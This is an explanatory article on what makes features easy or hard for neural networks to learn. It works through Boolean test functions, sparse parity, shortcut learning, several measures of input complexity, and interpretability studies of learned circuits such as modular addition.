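# What makes a feature easy or hard for a neural network to learn

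## What does it mean for a feature to be easy or hard to learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for "cat". The weights are random at first, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves the weights using examples paired with correct answers. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from those answers. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this process thousands or millions of times.

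This procedure doesn't specify which patterns in the input the network should use. In labelled animal photographs, the outline, fur, colours and background may all correlate with the label to some degree. Networks learn some of these patterns early in training, some late and some never. When several patterns would each be enough to predict the label, networks tend to rely on the easiest one, though "easiest" is hard to define.

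A feature is a property of the input, written as a function from inputs to values. "Has stripes" is a feature of a photograph, and so is "the top left pixel is dark". The target function is the rule that gives the correct answer for every input in the task, including those absent from training. A feature may match the target function on every input or only on most of them.

Training data alone doesn't determine the target function. Suppose the inputs are the 32 strings of five bits, and a network has been trained on 20 of them with their labels. Each of the other 12 could be labeled 0 or 1, so 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 different functions fit the training data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with one of these functions rather than another. Every learner needs such a bias, because all 4,096 fit the data equally well.

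Simplicity bias, the inductive bias that researchers discuss most, is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions or features. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters et al., 2026) points to a growing body of evidence for it across many domains and several measures of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects quite different definitions of simplicity from earlier work. By one definition, a feature is simple if a boundary with few straight pieces separates the classes. By others, it is simple if it has a low frequency, if a network with few weights can learn it, if a linear classifier can read it off the network before training, or if a short program computes it. Paren expects these definitions to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. That may well be right, but most of the controlled evidence comes from such functions, so a claim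 of simplicity bias means little unless it specifies the measure.

### Three functions of a bit string

Three such constructed functions serve as examples throughout. Each takes a string of bits and returns a single bit. The definitions follow *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026).

- FIRST returns the first bit of the string.
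- MAJORITY returns 1 if the string has more ones than zeros, and 0 otherwise.
- PARITY returns 1 if the number of ones is even, and 0 if it is odd. (Some authors use the opposite convention, which only swaps the two labels.)

For the string 01101, FIRST gives 0 because the first bit is 0, MAJORITY gives 1 because there are three ones and two zeros, and PARITY gives 0 because the number of ones is odd. Changing the fourth bit gives 01111, which changes PARITY to 1 but leaves FIRST and MAJORITY the same. Changing any other single bit of 01101 would also change PARITY.

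A person could check all three in a few seconds, but they differ greatly in how hard they are for small networks to learn. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of 100 bits. The models had two to six layers and saw 10,000 training examples per task. Every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned the task perfectly, while the models trained on PARITY failed to learn it.

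### Expressible and learnable

Some settings of a transformer's weights compute PARITY, but training doesn't find them. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the minimum is two layers. The known two-layer designs rely on assumptions that don't match practice, such as each position being given the length of the whole string, so the paper also presents a four-layer design that drops those assumptions.

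A function is expressible by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list three possible reasons why a network's accuracy does not improve. The network may have overfitted, fitting its training examples but getting new ones wrong. The loss, as a function of the weights, may be too rugged for gradient descent to find its minimum. Or there may be no good setting of the weights, which is the only one of the three that is a failure of expressivity.

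Accuracy on the training examples helps to distinguish these explanations. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on the parity of 8 bits, with 65,536 training examples. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so each appeared about 256 times. After 2,048 steps, accuracy on a sample of those training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, where guessing gives 50%. An overfitted network would score high on these examples, so overfitting doesn't explain the failure. A lack of expressivity looks unlikely too, since a table with 256 rows could store every answer. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimisation.

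Paren also trained a small transformer, with a learning rate (the size of the steps) ten times lower and up to 10,000 steps, and it reliably learned the parity of 8 unknown positions among 16 bits from 8,000 examples. That task seems harder than the one Altabaa's networks failed. Small transformers can therefore learn parity, but whether they do depends heavily on the training recipe, whereas both Kövér's and Altabaa's transformers learned MAJORITY without trouble.

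These results also come from small networks that start from random weights and must answer in one pass. Altabaa and colleagues gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). When it could reason in intermediate steps, it solved most of them up to length 128, and they do not list PARITY among the exceptions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 and four other language models all failed at PARITY at that length. Intermediate steps let a model keep a running tally, updated one bit at a time.

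### Ways to measure ease

If "learnable" depends on what counts as feasible, then ease comes in degrees, and something has to measure them. Researchers use at least six yardsticks:

- the number of training examples a network needs before it answers new inputs correctly
- the number of training steps it needs
- the size of the smallest network that succeeds
- the share of random starts that succeed, when the same network trains many times from different initial weights
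- the order in which a network acquires several features during one training run
- how much a trained network relies on the feature when another feature also predicts the label

The first four can be traded against one another. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows this for sparse parity, the parity of k unknown positions among n input bits. The paper compares the problem to a light bulb with n switches, of which only k do anything, and each of those k always toggles the bulb. The learner sees random switch settings and the state of the bulb, and must work out which k switches matter.

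For a noisy form of gradient descent, they proved a lower bound on what this costs. To succeed with probability δ on every possible choice of the k positions, a network roughly needs

weights × steps × examples > (δ / 2) × (number of ways to choose k positions out of n).

With 50 switches there are 19,600 ways to choose three and about 15.9 million ways to choose six, so the resources needed for learning rise quickly with k. The bound does not fix the mix of resources. Part of the requirement can be met by using a large network, a large dataset or a long training run, or by making many attempts and accepting that many will fail.

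About 200,000 training runs with real two-layer networks confirmed this. Edelman and colleagues varied the width of the network (the number of units in its hidden layer) from 10 to 100,000, and the dataset from 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples, in fewer steps and from a larger share of random starts. Edelman and colleagues explain this by comparing hidden units to lottery tickets. A few units happen to start with weights that favour the right positions, which lets them find the answer from less data, and a wider network is more likely to contain such units. The width, the number of examples, the number of steps and the share of successful starts therefore depend on one another, so a figure for any one of them holds only for particular values of the other three.

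That is how two measures of ease can give opposite verdicts on the same task. Altabaa and colleagues graded a task as easy if at least one run scored above 90%, on a scale where guessing counts as zero, at their longest input length of 256 bits. Sparse parity with a few hidden positions passed. Yet at every length from 64 bits up, at most one run in 25 succeeded. By the "can it ever work" standard the task is easy, and by the share of successful runs it is very hard. (The 25 runs include some with only 256 training examples, so a shortage of data accounts for part of the failure and bad luck for the rest.)

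Adding training examples can also increase the number of steps a network needs. Paren trained small transformers for 10,000 steps on the parity of 9 unknown positions among 18 bits. With 8,000 training examples, the networks got 76% of new strings right. With 80,000, they got 50%, which is chance, and they did no better on the strings they had trained on. When Paren raised the number of steps to 100,000, the networks with 80,000 examples reached 100%, so the extra examples had slowed the optimisation without preventing the networks from learning the answer. In the same study, multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit receives every output of the layer before, got better with more data when the number of steps was fixed. Whether more examples help therefore depends on the number of steps and the type of network.

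Whether a feature counts as learnable also depends on input length. Kövér and colleagues proved that for almost every setting of a transformer's weights, the network fails to compute FIRST on long enough strings if it must answer with a fixed minimum confidence. FIRST is unlearnable by that standard, but the theorem only applies beyond some threshold length, which may be longer than any input used in practice. All of their trained networks computed FIRST correctly at 100 bits, so the experiment is the better guide for practical purposes.

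### Predictivity and availability

The last measure on the list, reliance, applies when a network can use more than one feature to predict the label. For example, a network might be trained on ten photographs, five of cats and five of elephants. The animal's outline indicates the correct label in nine of them, but in the tenth a cat is curled into an unrecognisable lump. Skin texture indicates the correct label in eight, because two of the cats are hairless and wrinkly. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the correct label, so the outline has a predictivity of 0.9 and the texture 0.8.

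Image classifiers often don't rely on the outline, even though these numbers favour it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. To account for such cases, the paper introduces availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Texture covers the animal's whole body and is visible in any small patch of it, whereas a network must combine many distant pixels to detect an outline.

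In their terms, the texture would be a shortcut feature, the easier one that works in training but may fail later, and the outline would be the core feature, the one that defines the task. Even a statistically optimal classifier would give some weight to a feature that is right 80% of the time, so Hermann and colleagues measure how closely the network's decisions follow each feature and subtract the reliance that such a classifier would show on the same data. The difference is the network's own bias. They found that networks can prefer the less predictive feature when the gap in availability is large enough.

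Predictivity can be measured by counting. Availability is much harder to pin down, as Paren points out, and explanations based on it can become circular if the only evidence that a texture was more available is that the network used it. Setting availability in advance avoids this problem. Hermann and colleagues did so in artificial datasets, where they made a feature more available by increasing its contribution to the input, or less available by passing it through several layers of nonlinear transformation. This works well when the experimenter builds the data, but applying it to natural photographs first requires a definition of what makes a feature available.

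### Input complexity and mechanism complexity

Two kinds of complexity can describe how hard a feature is to learn. Input complexity is how much it takes to express the feature in terms of the raw input, before any learning happens. It depends on how many entries of the input the feature involves, whether those entries are in fixed positions, and how widely their values can vary. Mechanism complexity is how much internal machinery a given network must build to detect the feature and act on it.

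The distinction comes from the web page of the *Simplicity-Bias Research Project* (2026), which calls the two "a priori" and "a posteriori" complexity. The project describes its work as "early and largely conceptual", with one toy experiment so far, so for now the distinction is a way to sort the questions and is not yet supported by a body of results.

FIRST depends on one bit in a fixed position, while MAJORITY and PARITY depend on every bit. If input complexity were just the number of bits involved, MAJORITY and PARITY would be equally complex, but their mechanisms differ in complexity. A transformer can compute MAJORITY by averaging all the bits and comparing the result with one half. For 01101 the average is 0.6, so the answer is 1. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that a single layer can do this, but that no single layer can compute PARITY.

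Mechanism complexity also depends on the network, even when the feature is the same. For example, a small pattern such as a whisker can appear anywhere in a photograph. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position by design, so one whisker detector covers the whole image. A multilayer perceptron doesn't share detectors across positions, so it must learn to detect the whisker separately at each one.

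The project page includes the difficulty of finding a mechanism in mechanism complexity. Separating a mechanism's size from the difficulty of finding it is cleaner, because a small mechanism can still be hard to find. For example, four layers are enough to compute PARITY, but Altabaa's four-layer networks performed close to chance on 8-bit strings after training.

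## How can the complexity of a feature in the input be measured?

Several measures of input complexity depend only on the feature's definition and on how the input is written down. Most come from the study of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one bit, so FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY are convenient test cases. Five bits form only 32 possible strings, so the numbers below can be checked by hand.

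### Entries, positions and formulas

The crudest measure is the number of input entries that a feature depends on. It can't distinguish MAJORITY from PARITY, because it ignores how the entries combine. It also ignores whether their positions are fixed. For example, "the first three bits are all ones" and "three ones in a row appear somewhere" both involve a three-bit pattern, but in a five-bit input the second pattern can start at the first, second or third bit.

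Formula size depends on how the entries combine. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014), the standard textbook on the subject, uses formulas that are an OR of ANDs. Each AND, called a term, is a list of conditions on single bits, such as "the first bit is 1 and the fourth is 0". The formula gives 1 if at least one term holds. Its size is the number of terms, and its width is the number of conditions in the longest term. Many formulas compute the same function, so the function's complexity is measured by the size of the smallest one.

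FIRST and "the first three bits are all ones" each need one term. "Three ones in a row appear somewhere" needs three terms, one for each starting position.

MAJORITY on five bits needs ten terms, one for each way to choose three bits and require them to be ones. With fewer terms, one term would have to cover two different strings with exactly three ones, such as 11100 and 11010. That term could require ones only where both strings have them, in at most two places. It would then also hold for a string with only two ones, here 11000, for which MAJORITY is 0.

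PARITY needs 16 terms. If a term left out one of the five bits, it would hold for two strings that differ only in that bit, and PARITY always differs between two such strings. Every term must therefore mention all five bits, so it holds for exactly one string. PARITY is true for 16 strings (1 with no ones, 10 with two and 5 with four), and each needs its own term. No function of five bits needs more than 16 terms, because the 32 strings form 16 pairs that differ only in the last bit, and one term is enough for each pair.

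Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) measure complexity with formulas of this type in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*. On longer strings, though, formula size barely distinguishes MAJORITY from PARITY. At 100 bits, MAJORITY needs about 10<sup>29</sup> terms and PARITY about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, but the transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained at that length learned MAJORITY perfectly and failed at PARITY.

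Formula size also depends heavily on which gates are allowed. A bound in O'Donnell's textbook implies that one extra layer of ANDs and ORs is enough to compute the parity of 100 bits with about 100,000 gates. A circuit that can also use XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, can compute it with 99 of them and a final negation.

### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function on a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings. *Trapped by simplicity* describes average sensitivity as a common measure of simplicity for Boolean functions.

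FIRST has sensitivity 1 on every string, because only the first bit matters. PARITY has sensitivity 5 on every string. MAJORITY has sensitivity 3 on the ten strings with three ones, because flipping any of those ones changes the result. It also has sensitivity 3 on the ten strings with two ones, because flipping any of the three zeros changes the result. It has sensitivity 0 on the remaining 12 strings, so its average sensitivity is (20 × 3) / 32 = 1.875.

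The gap grows with length. Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, gives the average sensitivity of PARITY on n bits as n, and that of MAJORITY as roughly √(2n/π). At 100 bits that is 100 against about 8, which fits the training results far better than formula size does. (The reasons why transformers struggle with sensitive functions have to do with their architecture.)

Average sensitivity also limits how often errors in the input change the output. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the chance that the output changes is at most p times the average sensitivity. With 100 bits and a 1% error rate, that chance is 1% for FIRST, at most 8% for MAJORITY, and 43% for PARITY, which is close to the 50% of a coin toss.

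A feature can have a low average sensitivity simply because it rarely occurs. "All five bits are ones" has an average sensitivity of 5/16, lower than that of FIRST, even though it depends on five times as many bits. For the same feature on 100 bits, the average is practically zero. The function returns 0 on almost every string and its neighbours, so flipping a bit almost never changes the output.

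An average can also hide large differences between strings. Kövér and colleagues therefore use the sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have each sensitivity. For five bits, all 32 strings have sensitivity 1 under FIRST, while under MAJORITY 12 strings have sensitivity 0 and 20 have sensitivity 3. MAJORITY has the higher average, but only MAJORITY has strings for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged.

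A very sensitive function always needs a large formula. O'Donnell's textbook proves that a function's average sensitivity is at most twice the width of any formula that computes it, and grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the formula's size. However, some functions with low sensitivity also need large formulas. MAJORITY on 100 bits, for example, has an average sensitivity of only 8 but still needs an enormous formula.

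### The Fourier expansion

A Boolean function can be broken down into parities, much as a sound can be broken down into pure tones. Suppose each 1 is written as +1 and each 0 as −1, in both the inputs and the output. O'Donnell (2012), in lectures also titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows that every function can then be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of input bits. Each product is, up to its sign, the parity of the bits in it. The degree of the function is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero weight.

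With the five bits written as x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>5</sub>, FIRST is x<sub>1</sub> and PARITY is −x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub>x<sub>5</sub>. MAJORITY is

3/8 × (sum of the five bits) − 1/8 × (sum of the ten products of three bits) + 3/8 × (product of all five bits).

For 01101, the bits add up to 1, the ten products of three add up to −2, and the product of all five is 1. The result is 3/8 + 2/8 + 3/8 = 1, which is the correct answer.

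The squares of the weights always add up to 1, so they show how much of the function is at each degree. For MAJORITY, the single bits account for 5 × (3/8)² = 45/64 of the total, or 70.3%. The products of three bits account for 10/64 (15.6%) and the product of all five for 9/64 (14.1%). The degree alone would be misleading here, because MAJORITY and PARITY both have degree 5 even though most of MAJORITY is at degree 1 and all of PARITY is at degree 5. MAJORITY's share at degree 1 stays large on long strings, where it tends to 2/π, about 64%.

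Average sensitivity equals the average degree, weighted by these shares. For MAJORITY, that gives (45 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 9 × 5) / 64 = 1.875, the same number as before.

Complexity can instead be measured by the number of products in the expansion. By this measure PARITY is as simple as FIRST, since both have one product, while MAJORITY has 16. González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026) study a finer version of this count in *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture*. Their measure, the spectral entropy, is how widely the squared weights are spread. It is 0 for FIRST and PARITY, and about 3.3 bits for MAJORITY. The conjecture is that the entropy of a Boolean function never exceeds some fixed multiple of its average sensitivity, and they prove it for several new classes of functions. Even if the conjecture is true for all Boolean functions, a low entropy doesn't imply a low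 sensitivity, because PARITY has zero entropy and high sensitivity.

The degree of the polynomial also depends on the arithmetic. If the bits stay as 0 and 1 and we add them modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, then PARITY is the sum of the bits plus 1, which has degree 1. In the same arithmetic, MAJORITY on five bits has degree 4.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If x is a list of five bits, each of the three functions can be written in a few characters of Python, as the last row of the table shows.

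| Measure, for five bits | FIRST | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits involved | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Terms in the smallest OR-of-ANDs formula | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1.875 | 5 |
| Fourier degree | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Fourier weight at degree 1 | 100% | 70.3% | 0% |
| Fourier weight at degree 5 | 0% | 14.1% | 100% |
| Products in the Fourier expansion | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Python expression | `x[0]` | `sum(x)>2` | `sum(x)%2==0` |

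Program lengths aren't very informative for five-bit inputs, because a complete table of outputs takes only 32 bits, which is no longer than the text `x[0]`. For 100-bit inputs, the table would have about 10<sup>30</sup> entries, while the program for MAJORITY would grow by only one character, to `sum(x)>50`, and the other two programs would stay the same.

Average sensitivity and program length differ most when PARITY is compared with a random function. If the 32 outputs are chosen by coin toss, flipping an input bit changes the output about half the time, so the average sensitivity is about 2.5, half that of PARITY. PARITY is therefore more complex than a random function by average sensitivity, but among the simplest functions by program length, at least on long strings. On those, a random table almost never has a description much shorter than itself.

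The hypothesis that "networks prefer simple functions" therefore means something different for each measure in the table. With average sensitivity, it predicts that networks will learn MAJORITY more easily than PARITY. With program length, it predicts hardly any difference, and with the number of Fourier products, it predicts that PARITY will be easier.

The problem is smaller when an experiment stays within one family of functions. Paren compares parities only with other parities and sets their difficulty by the length of the bit string. This is reasonable because a parity of more bits also has higher sensitivity, higher degree and a larger formula.

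### Changing the encoding

All these measures except program length can change drastically when the same information is encoded differently. For example, we can replace the first bit of a five-bit string with the string's parity, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. No information is lost, because the old first bit can be recovered from the new string. But the old string's PARITY and FIRST swap places in most of the table. The old PARITY now depends only on the new first bit, so its average sensitivity is 1 and its formula has one term. The old FIRST is now the parity of all five new bits, with an average sensitivity of 5 and a formula of 16 terms.

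Ordinary encodings differ in the same way. In binary, where 13 is written as 01101, whether a number is odd depends only on the last bit. In decimal, it depends only on the last digit. If numbers are written as rows of tally marks, with 13 as 13 ones followed by zeros, oddness depends on every position up to the largest number allowed.

The number of entries a feature involves depends on how the image is represented. If the input is a list of pixels, "the top left pixel is dark" involves one entry, and the average brightness of an 8 × 8 block involves 64. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of this size and replaces the 64 brightness values in each block with 64 weighted sums of them, which is mathematically a rotation to new axes. One of these sums is proportional to the block's average brightness, so average brightness now involves one entry, while the brightness of a single pixel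 involves 64. Formula size and average sensitivity are defined for bits, so they would need new definitions to apply to these sums.

Language models receive text as tokens, which are numbered chunks that are often whole words. The feature "the word contains the letter r" is easy to define over letters as "some position holds an r". If the whole word is one token, the model gets a single number, and the feature has to be defined by a list of all the token numbers whose text contains an r. This makes the feature simpler when measured by the number of input entries it involves, which drops from several to one, but far more complex when measured by the length of a formula over token numbers.

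A feature's input complexity depends on how the input is encoded, so any claim about it is incomplete without the encoding. For the same reason, changing the encoding may make a hard feature easier for a network to learn.

Changing the encoding affects Kolmogorov complexity much less. A program for the old encoding also works for the new one if it first converts the input back, so the shortest program grows by at most the length of the converter. For the five-bit example and the JPEG rotation, the converter is a few lines of code. But a converter from tokens to letters can be long, because it has to include the model's whole vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more.

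### What program length leaves out

The best-known problem with Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is more than a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, and no program that short can print such a string. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to show that a shorter one doesn't exist. Researchers often use the size of a compressed file as a substitute, which is also only an upper limit.

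Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Changing languages increases a function's complexity by at most the length of a translator between them, which is the same for every function. This constant hardly matters for very complex objects, but the three expressions in the table are only 4, 8 and 11 characters long, and a translator could easily take thousands. A language with a built-in PARITY command would make PARITY the shortest of the three. So the ranking of simple features, which matter most for simplicity bias, depends largely on the choice of language. One could choose a language whose commands match the operations of a transformer, but the measure would then depend on facts about the network.

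Finally, Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For example, the feature "White can force a win from this chess position" has a low Kolmogorov complexity because the rules of chess and an exhaustive search fit in a short program, but the search would take longer than the age of the universe. A network that answers in one pass performs a limited number of operations, so it can't run that program. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. This also makes the measure computable, although computing it is usually far too slow to be useful.

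### Logical formulas

The *Simplicity-Bias Research Project* proposes measuring input complexity with descriptive complexity, a branch of mathematical logic that measures a property by the kind of logical formula needed to define it. A first-order formula can use the phrases "there is a position" and "for every position", which logicians call quantifiers. One of several scales is quantifier rank, which is how deeply these phrases are nested. "There is a position that holds a 1" has rank 1, and "there is a position that holds a 1, and every later position holds a 0" has rank 2. A second-order formula can also refer to sets of positions, or to relations between positions.

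These scales are meant for strings of any length, because a formula for five-bit strings could just list every case. FIRST has rank 0 if the language has a name for the first position. No first-order formula defines PARITY for all lengths, but a second-order formula does, because it can refer to a set of positions, here those at which the running count of ones is odd. The first position is in the set if it holds a 1. Each later position is in the set if it holds a 1 or the position before it is in the set, but not both. PARITY is 1 if the last position is not in the set.

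Sets of positions aren't enough to define MAJORITY, so the formula has to use a relation that pairs every 0 with a different 1 and leaves at least one 1 over. By this measure MAJORITY is more complex than PARITY, which is the opposite of what the training results would suggest. The measure again depends heavily on the vocabulary, since a language that included the phrase "for more than half of the positions" would define MAJORITY in one step.

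The classical theory deals with finite structures, each a finite set of positions with yes-or-no relations between them. The input of a neural network is usually an array of real numbers, and according to the project page, the theory would have to be adapted. At a minimum, the adapted theory would need to specify what a formula may do with the numbers. For example, "the average brightness is above one half" is hard to express if a formula can only compare numbers, but takes one short line if it can also add up all the entries.

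A formula's complexity in the language would also have to include the precision of its constants. The outputs of any five-bit function can be stored in the first 32 binary digits of a single number. If that number added nothing to a formula's complexity, and formulas could multiply and round, then one short formula could look up the right digit, and every function of five bits would be about equally simple.

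A useful measure for networks would probably also have to allow for error, and be based on the shortest formula that is right on most inputs. "The brightness of this pixel is exactly 0.5" is a very short formula, but it may be true of almost no photograph, and a tiny amount of noise makes it false. A measure that allows for error would depend on the distribution of the data as well as on the feature.

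## How can the complexity of the mechanism inside the network be measured?

Measuring a mechanism's complexity requires a network that has already learned the feature. Researchers use three main approaches: they take the network apart and count the pieces that compute the feature, test how many layers the input must pass through before a simple decoder can read the feature, or measure how precise the weights must be.

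### Reading the mechanism

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one particular task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) treat a circuit as a graph whose nodes are single units and the channels through which layers read and write, and whose edges are the nonzero weights between them. To find a circuit, they delete as many nodes as they can while the network still performs the task to a fixed standard. Deleting a node means freezing it at its average value, so it no longer carries information about the input. They measure the circuit's size by counting the edges that remain.

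One of their small language models, trained on Python code, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head (the part of a transformer that copies information from one position to another) uses the first unit to locate the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

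These counts depend heavily on the network. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. In ordinary networks that predicted code equally well, the circuits for the same tasks were roughly 16 times larger. The counts are also upper limits, because the deletion procedure leaves some unnecessary nodes. The count for closing a string isn't really comparable with the count for deciding whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, because the bracket circuit came from a different model and Gao and colleagues merged some of its redundant nodes by hand. That circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, although they consider the bracket task more complex.

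The best-known circuit performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums with a modulus of 113. It learned to get the rest right, and they worked out from its weights how it did so:

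1. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a goes to the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It uses five such circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, going from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a full turn.
2. On each circle, it turns the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. Full turns make no difference on a circle, so this gives the remainder automatically.
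3. For every possible answer c, it takes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c on each circle, and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

A single circle would work in principle, but only by a tiny margin. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands almost exactly one full turn from the correct one, because 8 × 14 = 112, so it scores 0.998 compared with 1 for the correct answer. With all five circles weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

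Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing nearly everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. The mechanism is compact. The weights that produce the output use only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, while a lookup table would need 12,769 entries.

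Later work corrected the second step. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some transformers average the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of the hour hand at half past twelve. So do the midpoints between 11 and 2 and between 12 and 1, while the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. All these pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The paper calls this method the Pizza, and it doesn't require the network to multiply. It fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle. The network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs that fail on one can be handled by another. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with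 one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that transformers with fixed attention learn the Pizza and that those with trainable attention learn the original method, the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained hundreds of networks and re-examined one of the original Clock networks. In both types of transformer, the first layer of units after attention received the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The original account was still right about the circles and the final cosines, but it was wrong about a step between them, even though it had passed demanding tests.

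The number of circles is a natural measure of this mechanism's size. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proved that this number only needs to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, six randomly chosen circles are enough for a modulus of 113 to give a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every wrong one by at least 10% of the correct answer's score. Eight are enough for a modulus of 1,130. In the paper's trained networks, the number of circles also grew logarithmically. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table of positions for the numbers use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. The mechanism for the same task can therefore be about ten times larger in one network than in another.

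A mechanism's apparent size also depends on the coordinates researchers use to describe it. As with input complexity, a poor choice can make something simple look complicated. Modular multiplication had seemed to need a much messier mechanism than addition, with all frequencies present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> (27 leaves a remainder of 6), so 2 × 6 is 3<sup>5</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead of by size left only a few frequencies and showed that the network was adding the exponents.

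### Finding the layer where a feature becomes readable

Reading circuits is slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each one, even in networks they had designed to be easy to read. Testing at which layer a feature becomes readable is much faster and works for thousands of features at once.

This requires a definition of "readable". Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It doesn't measure how readable the information is, because it assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. For example, if we encrypt every photograph in a dataset with the same key, the encrypted photographs have exactly as much mutual information with the label "cat" as the originals did, because encryption is reversible. But a network without the key would find them far harder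 to learn from.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, use this example to motivate V-information, an earlier measure that limits the decoder to a chosen set V:

V-information from x to z = H<sub>V</sub>(z) − H<sub>V</sub>(z | x).

H<sub>V</sub>(z | x) is the average uncertainty about z, in bits, that remains when the best decoder in V is given x, and H<sub>V</sub>(z) is the average uncertainty when the best decoder is given no input. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H<sub>V</sub>(z) − H<sub>V</sub>(z | x) is the ordinary mutual information between x and z.

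For example, take two random bits and let z be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The two bits determine z completely, so their mutual information with z is 1 bit. But no linear decoder can do better than guessing, so the V-information for linear decoders is 0. Since z equals the sum of the bits minus twice their product, a linear decoder can read z perfectly if a layer of the network also computes the product, and the V-information rises to 1 bit. Processing the input can never increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information, which is much of what a network's layers do.

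Fel and colleagues turned this into a score for each feature. They trained linear probes, which are simple linear decoders that take a network's internal activations as input, after each layer, and defined

K = 1 − the average V-information over all layers.

A high K means a hard feature. In a four-layer network, a yes-or-no feature that splits the data evenly has a K of 0 if a probe can read it perfectly after every layer, and 0.75 if a probe can read it only after the last.

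They applied the score to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which they had trained on ImageNet to an accuracy of 78.9%. They used an algorithm to extract 10,000 features from the layer before the output, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and they interpreted groups of similar features by looking at the images that activate them.

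| Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | low image quality, parts of people, trademarks |
| High | ears, curves, whiskers, insect legs |

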